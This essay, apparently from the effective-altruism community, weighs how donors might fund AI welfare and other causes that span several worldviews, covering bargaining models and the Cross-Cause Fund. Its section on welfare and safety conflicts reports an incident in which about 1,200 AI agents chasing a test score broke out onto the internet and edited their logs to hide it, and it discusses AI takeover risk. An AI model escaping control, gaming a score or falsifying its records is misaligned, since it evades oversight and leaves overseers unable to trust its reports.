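Public interest in AI welfare is growing faster than it did for insects or shrimp. A commenter on *Digital minds*, an essay about precaution, wrote that a Cambridge course on the subject drew over 3,000 applications and admitted fewer than 100 people. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness three years after the company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed its chatbot was sentient. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Pope Leo XIV addressed AI consciousness in his encyclical on AI, which denies that such systems have experiences. By contrast, Birnbaum had heard that only 10 to 15 people worked full-time on insect welfare, and he doubted that the subject would gain similar status. Attention also brings opposition, and Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly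 prohibit AI personhood.

The timing may be different too. Birnbaum cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that factory farming persists largely because it became entrenched before people had thought seriously about its morality. Campaigners for hens had to fight an established industry, while people concerned about AI systems may still be able to influence how an industry treats these systems from the start. That is a reason to prepare early, but not necessarily to legislate early, because bad norms can become entrenched as easily as good ones. When researchers interviewed 29 experts on the governance of digital minds in early 2026, almost all opposed legislation for now.

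### The case for waiting

A donor could accept all these differences and still decide to give very little. OscarD (2026) describes the reasoning, then argues against it, in *Is AI welfare work puntable?* Progress on AI welfare may require breakthroughs in the philosophy of mind, a notoriously hard field. If people keep control of advanced AI, systems better than any human at philosophy and neuroscience could later do the equivalent of millions of years of research in a few months or years. Researchers would also have many more kinds of AI to study. Today's models, even if they matter morally, will be few compared with the digital minds of the far future. On this view, a long-termist should first prevent an AI takeover, then let AI do the welfare research, and only then settle how to treat digital minds.

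OscarD's main reply is that nobody can count on such an orderly sequence. An AI system or a small group of people might seize power and lock in their values before anyone has done the research. Or nobody might be in charge, and different groups might colonise space with whatever views they held. Early views about digital minds would matter a great deal in either case. OscarD thinks both are likely enough that the possibility of a wise solution later makes present work only a few times less valuable, not hundreds of times.

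But some of OscarD's other figures support waiting. Suppose a future that follows careful reflection is worth 100 units and a future without it is worth 5. Raising the chance of careful reflection by one percentage point is then worth 0.95 units, while making the worse futures 1% better is worth at most 0.05. This comparison would change if the worse futures contained enough suffering to be worth less than nothing, which OscarD thinks could result from settling space without sound policies on AI welfare.

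Another argument for waiting is that some people will eventually copy their minds into computers. These digital people may become numerous and powerful, and they would have good reason to protect minds like theirs. OscarD thinks this also makes present work only a few times less valuable, because digital people might not protect AI systems that were never human in the same way.

### Are the available levers too weak?

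Birnbaum has more practical reasons for thinking that interventions would achieve less than he had expected. Future AI systems would probably rediscover any deep theoretical insight that people reached now, and problems affecting nearer-term systems may be too hard to solve in time. Public sympathy may also disappear once acting on it becomes expensive, as it often has for animals, in which case companies' incentives will matter more than research. Without a reliable sign of good or bad experience, it is also hard to tell whether a measure helps.

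OscarD guesses that AI welfare gets 50 to 100 times less money than AI safety. If the two fields would otherwise deserve equal budgets, each of OscarD's two arguments for waiting cuts the value of AI welfare work to a third, and every doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of extra good, then AI safety should get nine times as much money. A gap of 50 to 100 times would be justified only if AI welfare work were also roughly 6 to 11 times less effective for some other reason. Weak levers could easily account for that, so the current gap may be about right. But anyone who thinks the levers are only two or three times weaker should want AI welfare to have several times its present budget.

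Small grants can also support a lot of work in a new field. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, Wild Animal Initiative has awarded $4.7 million to 72 research projects since 2023, an average of about $65,000, and it recruited 170 people to its research community in 2024. The first researchers in a field also shape its methods and reputation. People may be harder to find than money, though. OscarD warns that AI safety loses a lot when someone leaves it for AI welfare. The Cambridge course drew thousands of applicants, which suggests that the field could recruit from outside AI safety, although applying for a course is much easier than doing good research.

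The case for waiting is weaker for some projects than for others. OscarD would postpone most hard technical and philosophical work but fund strategy, modest policy proposals and the growth of the field now. Longview has moved partly in this direction. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), Zach Freitas-Groff wrote that he had become relatively more interested in how society should respond to AI systems that might have moral status, or seem to. But Caviola thinks that if advanced AI arrives soon, there may be no time to build legal institutions, and that technical design would then matter more. A donor who isn't sure how soon advanced AI will arrive has a reason to fund both technical and policy work.

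### Soil animals as a rival

A more radical objection comes from Grilo (2025), in *Increasing the welfare of soil animals will remain much more cost-effective*. Grilo assumes that each computer operation produces as much welfare in an AI system as in a healthy human brain, which he thinks is generous to AI. He estimates that a brain performs about 3.16 × 10²² operations a year, and that the best-value hardware in late 2023 performed 4.2 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. A dollar therefore buys AI welfare equivalent to about 0.00013 years, or one hour and ten minutes, of healthy human life, and the equivalent of a full year costs about $7,500.

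Grilo compares this with a fund that saves human lives. The people it saves need more farmland, which he thought would leave fewer soil animals. If those animals have bad lives, that means less suffering. On his preferred assumptions, the fund does 530 million times as much good per dollar as running happy AI systems. For the AI systems to match the fund, hardware's value for money would have to double 29 times, which would take about 61 years at the pace he used.

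One weakness is that Grilo estimates the cost of creating a mind, while most AI welfare work tries to improve systems that companies already pay to run. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing. On Grilo's assumptions, this would support about 1.3 million human-equivalent years of welfare. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of improving those years by 1% would gain the equivalent of about 1,300 years in expectation, ten times as much per dollar as Grilo's figure. That would only reduce the advantage from 530 million times to about 53 million times.

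The estimate for soil animals is much more fragile. By December 2025 Grilo was very uncertain whether these animals had good or bad lives, and even whether more farmland would reduce their numbers. He now recommends research on such questions before anyone tries to change land use. His original estimate also rated the fund about 100,000 times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns, so a donor who still gives to those campaigns is already not acting on that estimate.

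Near-term AI welfare still compares poorly when soil animals are left out. Through its effects on people alone, the fund would do about 1,100 times as much good per dollar as running AI systems, and about 110 times as much as the imaginary grant. On these assumptions, the case for AI welfare has to depend on much more efficient digital minds, the long-term future or benefits to people.

In reply, Caviola raised two of those possibilities, asking whether AI systems might produce welfare far more efficiently than human brains and whether norms set now could prevent large-scale suffering later. Grilo knew of no principled way to estimate the first. He was pessimistic about the second, comparing an attempt to influence AI welfare 61 years from now to an attempt made 61 years ago to influence AI welfare today. Birnbaum thought the conclusion could be wrong if large numbers of digital minds arrived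 within a few decades and early research had an outsized effect on how people treated them.

### When welfare and safety conflict

The argument for waiting on AI welfare has so far treated AI safety as more urgent, but the two goals can also conflict. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) acknowledges that many standard safety tests deceive a model about its situation, which would be ethically troubling if models had interests. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) studies a similar trade-off using variants of constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles. Its concern is that, for very powerful AI systems, the conditions in which a system would flourish seem to conflict with those that best protect people from catastrophe.

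Suleyman makes the sharpest version of this complaint: he thinks a system that believes it may be conscious and have rights could be impossible to control. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to get the best possible score on a test, exchanged over 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people had unfairly imprisoned them. He doesn't suggest that these agents did believe this, so the incident shows that AI agents are already difficult to control, but not whether concern for their welfare would make them more so.

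*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that AI welfare and AI safety have a common interest. If models have internal states that work like distress or contentment, those states will affect behaviour whether or not the models feel anything, so safety researchers should study them. OscarD adds that a powerful system undecided about seizing control would have less to gain from it if people had already satisfied most of its preferences. This argument is about what the system wants, which may differ from what is good for it.

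Legal rights divide opinion most. One expert quoted in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) argued that people will grant AI systems rights that require sacrifices only if people benefit too, and that property and contract rights could both improve AI welfare and help to prevent human extinction. Hoel and Aguirre think that almost any rights for AI lead down a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. Suppose a campaign for property and contract rights scores 1.2 for AI welfare. A safety score of 0.3 would bring its total to 1.5, enough to deserve funding, but a safety score of −0.7 would bring it to 0.5, which isn't enough. The next grant would be better spent on finding out which view is closer to the truth than on campaigning for either side.

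### Telling an orphan from a weak cause

A donor can't learn much by asking whether AI welfare as a whole deserves a budget, because the projects differ so much. The following test works on one project at a time:

1. Describe the project and its cost in enough detail that someone could reject it.
2. Ask people who hold each worldview to score it separately, including any harm. Count worldviews that want the same result only once.
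3. If any single score reaches 1, the project already has a natural home. It may need someone to notice it, but it isn't an orphan by value.
4. Otherwise, cut every positive score by a quarter to allow for optimism, leave the negative ones alone, and add them up. A total below 1 means that the project is weak or too uncertain to fund yet.
5. If the total is still at least 1, find out why nobody has paid. The project is an orphan if nobody was responsible for it, or if each manager looked only at their own part of the benefit. If a competent funder considered all the benefits and still said no, check the scores again.

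Research on whether models report their own internal states accurately is a good candidate. If it scores, at a guess, 0.7 for AI safety, 0.4 for a doner who cares about the AI systems themselves, and 0.3 for a science funder, the total is 1.4, or 1.05 after the cut, which just passes. Quiet work on legal options might also pass if it doesn't make people less safe.

Research on theories of consciousness with no practical use looks like a weaker candidate for funding, because better AI may soon do the same work faster. A campaign for broad AI rights isn't a good candidate unless someone can show that its effect on safety isn't seriously negative. Measures meant only to make current models more comfortable are hard to score, but if they cost almost nothing, companies can adopt them without philanthropic funding.

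When Good Ventures ruled out digital minds projects in 2024, it published no estimate of what they would achieve, and Coefficient Giving still appears to have no team looking for such projects. Coefficient Giving's lack of a programme is therefore only weak evidence that the projects are bad. Longview lists about $2.5 million in vetted but unfunded projects, which is modest evidence that some are good.

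AI welfare seems to include a few projects that are probably orphans and more that can wait. That would justify funding the best projects on Longview's list and seeing whether there are equally good uses for the next few million dollars. It wouldn't justify a budget anywhere near that of AI safety.

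## How could a cause that serves several worldviews be paid for?

Project A, the imaginary farming project, scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in three buckets. Its total of 1.2 makes it worth funding, but no manager would pay for all of it. The most direct solution is for the managers to split the cost.

### Sharing the cost

Suppose A costs $1 million and each manager pays in proportion to their score. The fourth column shows what each manager would have to spend on the bucket's weakest grants to do as much good.

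| Bucket | Score | Payment | Value of the benefit | Benefit per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | 0.5 | $417,000 | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| Animal-inclusive | 0.4 | $333,000 | $400,000 | 1.2 |
| Long-termist | 0.3 | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 |

Other splits could work, because the managers would together pay up to $1.2 million for a project that costs $1 million. They could bargain over how to share the $200,000 difference.

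A fixed formula prevents most of the arguing, but managers can gain by understating their interest. If the animal-inclusive manager reports a score of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the reported total falls to 1 and the project still goes ahead. This manager then pays $200,000 for a project they value at $400,000. The other two pay $500,000 and $300,000, exactly what the project is worth to them, so they gain nothing. If the human-centric manager then reports 0.4 instead of 0.5, the total drops to 0.9 and the project is not funded. A donor could ask outside reviewers for the scores instead, though they will usually know less about a field than its manager does.

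Shared benefits are also easy to count twice. Suppose 0.25 of the long-termist score comes from protecting people alive today from a pandemic, and the human-centric manager has already counted that benefit. Without the duplicate, A's total is 0.95 and A shouldn't get a grant. Both managers can fairly count preventing the same pandemic only if they value it for different reasons, such as preventing deaths now and protecting later generations.

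Funders sometimes share costs by matching, where one pays a set amount for each dollar that others give. EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would match donations to EA Funds instead of making a fixed grant. This was partly so that EA Funds could be more independent and support work that it rated more highly than Open Philanthropy did. Some fund managers had thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker considered necessary.

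Matching can also discourage managers from waiting for others to pay. If the managers of the other two buckets will cover 58 cents of every dollar for A, but only when the human-centric manager pays the remaining 42, the human-centric manager gets 50 cents' worth of good for 42 cents and can't get it for less by holding out. This works only if the matching money depends on the other donor's contribution. A funder who would have paid the full amount anyway gives other donors a false reason to contribute.

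### Deals between worldviews

Managers could also trade over a whole budget, or over several years. Open Philanthropy considered such deals in its 2018 plan. For example, long-termists might get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century rose above a certain level, and near-termists might get more if it fell below another. Each side would get extra money when it had the stronger case for spending.

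Open Philanthropy also considered honouring deals that the two sides might have made before anyone knew how large the risks were. Nobody had made these deals, so staff would have had to guess the terms, and they had no settled method for doing so.

Trades would address Sempere's complaint that fixed yearly budgets can leave both sides worse off than necessary. Lending between budgets would help too, but one person who replied to Sempere warned that if people worried about AI grow more alarmed every year, they may keep borrowing from the farm animal budget and never repay it. Separate budgets are useful partly because they protect each worldview's money in case another worldview is badly wrong. Sempere disliked the idea that the relative value of two causes might depend on who bargained hardest.

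Philosophers have developed more exact versions of this idea for people who can't decide between moral theories. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. They favour proportional chances voting, a lottery in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. The majority can't ignore the minority under this rule, so both have a reason to compromise.

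Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from the mathematician John Nash instead of voting. For each possible agreement, they take what each side would gain compared with no agreement. They raise each gain to the power of the probability that the person assigns to that side's theory, multiply the results and choose the agreement with the highest product.

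Adapting one of their examples, suppose a donor has $1 million left and gives equal weight to an advocate for hens and an advocate for pandemic prevention. Each advocate values spending all the money on their own cause at 1 and spending it all on the other's at 0. Both would value a shared project at 0.7, compared with 0.5 for dividing the money equally between the two causes.

Suppose both get 0 if they fail to agree. Dividing the money gives a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the shared project gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. (The powers are left out because equal weights don't change the ranking.) No mixture of the three options does better, so the formula selects the shared project. It would do so even if the weights were unequal, as long as each side had at least 30%. The joint rule also selects the shared project, because the project's total score is 1.4.

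The split can depend on what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose the advocates still have equal bargaining weight, but without an agreement the hen advocate would control 65% of the money and the pandemic advocate 35%. The formula then gives five-sixths of the money to the shared project and one-sixth to hens. The hen advocate ends up with 0.75 and the pandemic advocate with about 0.58, so both do better than they would without an agreement.

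Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that when the bargaining is only a metaphor, there may be no fact about what would happen without an agreement. A foundation with separate buckets has less trouble with this, since without one each manager could spend their own budget. The outcome can also depend on whether the two sides bargain over one grant or over everything at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of its main rival, which rates every option by each theory and picks the option with the highest weighted average.

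Other philosophers give each theory control of some of the money from the start. In *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an imaginary agent for each theory receives resources in proportion to a person's confidence in that theory, and the agents then bargain with one another. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar split, in which someone 60% confident in a theory that favours global health would give 60% of her donations to global health. A donor with worldview buckets already does something close to this.

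But splitting the money isn't enough by itself. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) show this in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* with the example of Jane, who is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes bringing anyone into existence. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Bed nets have some value under both theories, but neither ranks them first. An agent acting alone for either theory will therefore never choose the nets, while agents who can make a binding deal have good reason to.

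Jane already knows about bed nets, her orphan cause, so a deal is enough to fund them. In a foundation, someone has to find the shared project and bring it to both managers before they can bargain over it, and the 2018 plan didn't assign that job to anyone.

### A budget outside the worldviews

Open Philanthropy also planned to set money aside for giving that might not rank first under any of its worldviews. Besides its budgets for science and policy, it wanted about 10% of its capital to go to "straightforward charity", meaning effective help for people in need that doesn't rely on exotic or speculative arguments. In practice, this meant following GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky thought he would have less trust in a donor who made no such commitment. Other board members worried that a foundation with only ambitious projects could more easily deceive itself.

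The budget was a minimum, so Open Philanthropy would add nothing if the worldview buckets already gave 10% of the capital to this kind of charity. Half of the 10% was a fixed share of each year's giving, and GiveWell could choose when to spend the other half. These calculations led to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017. Karnofsky thought less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% would be too much.

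Open Philanthropy based this budget on an intuition that it admitted it could not fully explain. The case for reserving money for an orphan cause could be clearer, because the managers' own scores would show that the buckets lose more by leaving the cause out than by paying for it.

Almost any charity can describe a benefit to several worldviews, so only projects that pass the five-step test for orphans should qualify. Each bucket's staff should score the projects, not the applicants. The budget should be fixed so that orphan causes compete with one another. For Coefficient Giving, 1% of the money it directs would be about $10 million a year, roughly what donors may now spend on AI welfare. Every grant should have an end date, after which the field has to qualify again or find other funding.

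A single reserve could also spread the cost of staff across several causes. A programme that costs $1 million to run and makes $2 million of grants with a total score of 1.2 isn't worth opening. But if one team could cover five such fields for the same $1 million, the donor would spend $11 million to do as much good as $12 million would have done elsewhere. So small a team might not judge five unfamiliar subjects well, though, and if staff cost $2 million, the donor would only break even.

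Few people are likely to defend reserved money when budgets tighten. UKRI called its scheme for research across councils highly effective but decided not to continue it in the same form. A reserve also would not help with the problem Moskovitz described, because it would give the donor a collection of small, unusual fields to worry about. It suits a donor who is willing to let other people choose the grants and to accept some they would not have chosen.

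### The Cross-Cause Fund

Donors can also pool their money in a fund that isn't tied to any one cause. On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among existing funds in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Rethink Priorities estimated that only 2% of effective altruism's research on priorities in 2025 compared projects across causes. The rest either compared whole causes or looked for the best projects within a single cause.

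The fund's researchers estimate what each recipient fund achieves, in units such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering prevented. They then score every fund under a set of worldviews, 14 at launch, that differ on the importance of animals, the distant future and risk. The model allocates a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's score as it receives more, because funds usually finance their best opportunities first.

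The researchers also have to choose how to combine the worldviews. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a donor with $10 million is 80% confident that very optimistic estimates should be distrusted and 20% confident that they should be taken at face value. Dividing the money between these worldviews by confidence gives $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risks. Averaging the scores, weighted by confidence, gives Sentinel Bio all $10 million. When optimistic estimates are taken at face value, Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹ because the score includes vast numbers of future people. GiveWell's scores are around 20,000, so Sentinel Bio's average is far higher even though its large score gets only 20% of the weight.

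For this reason, Rethink Priorities doesn't rely on one method. It used nine at launch, and its *Methodology* now describes six. Each method produces its own allocation, and the fund takes a weighted average of them. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the fund prioritizes bargaining methods such as Nash's, which stop one extreme view from taking the whole budget.

At launch the money could go to eight funds:

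- GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund
- the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds for farm animals run by The Navigation Fund
- Longview's funds for nuclear weapons policy and for AI safety
- Sentinel Bio

None of these is an AI welfare fund. Rethink Priorities listed digital minds and AI welfare only among its "longer-term opportunities", along with a fund specifically for wild animals. In November 2026 AI welfare was still only under consideration for the longer term, behind climate change and the protection of democracy. Rethink Priorities planned to examine Macroscopic Ventures, but Longview's Digital Sentience Fund wasn't on its list. It warns against reading an omission as a negative judgment, because it left out many strong funds for lack of staff time.

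Under the selection rules, a fund can join only if Rethink Priorities can obtain or model its cost-effectiveness. This is very hard for AI welfare while nobody knows how many possible moral patients a grant would reach. The model also now separates the chance that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. Under a cautious worldview, helping a being that may feel nothing can therefore be treated as a gamble, which would probably count heavily against AI welfare. Rethink Priorities might also have a conflict of interest, because it researches AI consciousness and has received grants from Longview.

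The Cross-Cause Fund wouldn't yet solve project A's problem either. It compares funds across causes, but at launch it measured each fund only by the usual results for its field, such as human benefits for health funds and animal benefits for animal funds. Wherever A applied, part of its value would have gone uncounted. The formula can add several kinds of benefit, and Rethink Priorities hopes to include indirect effects, but somebody has to estimate them first. The fund also supports other funds, not individual projects, so one of those funds would have to find A.

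Nick Laing, a reader of the announcement, thought the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, which could affect the many judgement calls in the model. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the project's leader had started out in global health and that publishing the assumptions let critics challenge them one by one. He also said that some people in each of the three fields thought the team was too friendly to at least one of the others.

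Chris Leong doubted that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world. The model had cut the value of work outside AI safety by 40% to allow for this. Davis admitted that the 40% came from informal conversations and his own judgement, but said raising it to 90% would not greatly change the share for animals. The model now lets users set a separate multiplier for each fund. The multiplier for an AI welfare fund might be above 1, because rapid progress could create many more minds to help.

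The fund is also small. Rethink Priorities distributed just over $700,000 in the first round. A 5% share for AI welfare would have been about $35,000, less than one research fellow's salary. The fund's recommendations could matter more if large donors started to follow them.

A consortium like the one behind Longview's first call for AI welfare proposals can make grants with less modelling, because each member can decide which proposals to support without agreeing with the others on the value of a digital mind. But if a member leaves, the remaining funders must cover the gap or make fewer grants.

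### Small donors and the gaps

Smaller donors could concentrate on whatever the largest one neglects. Ariel Simnegar argues for this in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* with the example of Alice, one of ten managers who each invest $1 million of a shared $10 million. The other nine put everything into shares. Alice wants the whole portfolio to be 70% shares and 30% bonds, so she should put her entire million into bonds, even though she prefers shares overall.

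Simnegar thought donors should treat charity the same way. He thought the largest share of effective altruism's money should go to the long-term future, but he gave his own money to animal welfare because he thought it was further below its proper share. He suggested that the causes Good Ventures was leaving, including invertebrates, wild animals and digital minds, might offer especially good opportunities.

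One commenter thought this advice was somewhat uncooperative. Suppose that half of 100 managers want only shares and half want equal amounts of shares and bonds. If each manager invests as they would like the whole portfolio to look, it ends up 75% shares and 25% bonds, a fair compromise. If those who want some bonds buy only bonds, the portfolio ends up half shares and half bonds, exactly as they wanted. Each side would also have a reason to hide its plans until the other had committed its money. Simnegar agreed that secrecy would be a terrible habit for donors.

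The commenter didn't think this objection applied to the causes that Good Ventures had left, because Open Philanthropy hadn't concluded that those causes deserved less money. Moskovitz had also described himself as "explicitly pro-funding by others", so small donors who took over these causes weren't working against his wishes.

A more practical worry is that when small donors fill a gap, a large donor can give less. Suppose a field needs $3 million, a foundation plans to give $2 million, and small donors raise the last $1 million. If the foundation would have paid the full $3 million without them, the field gains nothing, and the small donors have in effect given $1 million to whatever the foundation funds instead. Rethink Priorities suggests that this may be less of a problem in small fields, where other funders are less likely to step in.

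AI welfare is a small field, and Coefficient Giving has announced no budget for it that it could withdraw. Small donors' money could still make a new programme seem less urgent, but it could also make one easier to start by giving Coefficient Giving tested organisations to support. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is stronger. A large donor could reduce the uncertainty by announcing how much it will give regardless of what others do, or by offering to match their donations.

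Donors can fill funding gaps only if they know where they are. A commenter on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* complained that there was a "terrible fog" around Open Philanthropy's thinking because even saying what it couldn't fund might reflect on Moskovitz. Small donors also lack the staff to judge technical proposals, so many would do better to add money to grants that a specialist has already checked. Simnegar accepted this advice for people who broadly trust the specialist's values.

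### Which arrangement suits which AI welfare project?

Research on whether AI models can accurately report their own internal states suits cost-sharing. The guessed value of a dollar spent on this work, relative to a dollar of each funder's last grant, was 0.7 for an AI safety funder, 0.4 for a donor who cares about the AI systems themselves and 0.3 for a science funder. If they split the cost of a $1 million study in proportion to these scores, they would pay $500,000, $286,000 and $214,000 respectively, and each would get 1.4 times the value per dollar of their last grant. Cutting the scores by a quarter to allow for optimism reduces the gain from 40% to 5%, or $50,000 in total. Three organisations could easily spend that much on negotiations, so they should agree on one formula and use it for many studies.

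Legal work is better suited to bargaining because some of it may do harm. Suppose a $1 million campaign for AI property and contract rights scores 1.2 for AI welfare and −0.7 for safety. Its supporters gain $200,000 more than they pay, but the safety budget would need $700,000 to offset the damage, so no deal can satisfy both. If safety funders respond by paying for a campaign against those rights, the two campaigns may cancel out, as Jane's donations did. As a compromise, both sides could support research into how such rights would affect safety.

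Fellowships and other field-building have modest value for many donors and need funding for several years. A specialist fund suits them, and Longview already runs one. To avoid building a new team, Coefficient Giving could set aside a small budget for Longview to spend. Longview's own fund mainly considers the long run, so if Coefficient Giving wanted to help current models, it could ask Longview to award part of the money based on near-term benefits.

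Independent checks on companies' claims about AI welfare are a good use of small donors' money. The companies shouldn't pay for these checks, and large donors may have investments in the companies or need their cooperation on safety. A group such as Eleos could pool many modest donations to fund them.

Ordinary science funders can support theoretical research on consciousness without believing that any AI system has welfare. The Cross-Cause Fund can offer little to AI welfare projects until somebody can estimate what an AI welfare fund achieves per dollar. Rethink Priorities could begin by publishing a rough range for that figure, even one too wide to justify a grant, so that donors could see which uncertainties matter most.
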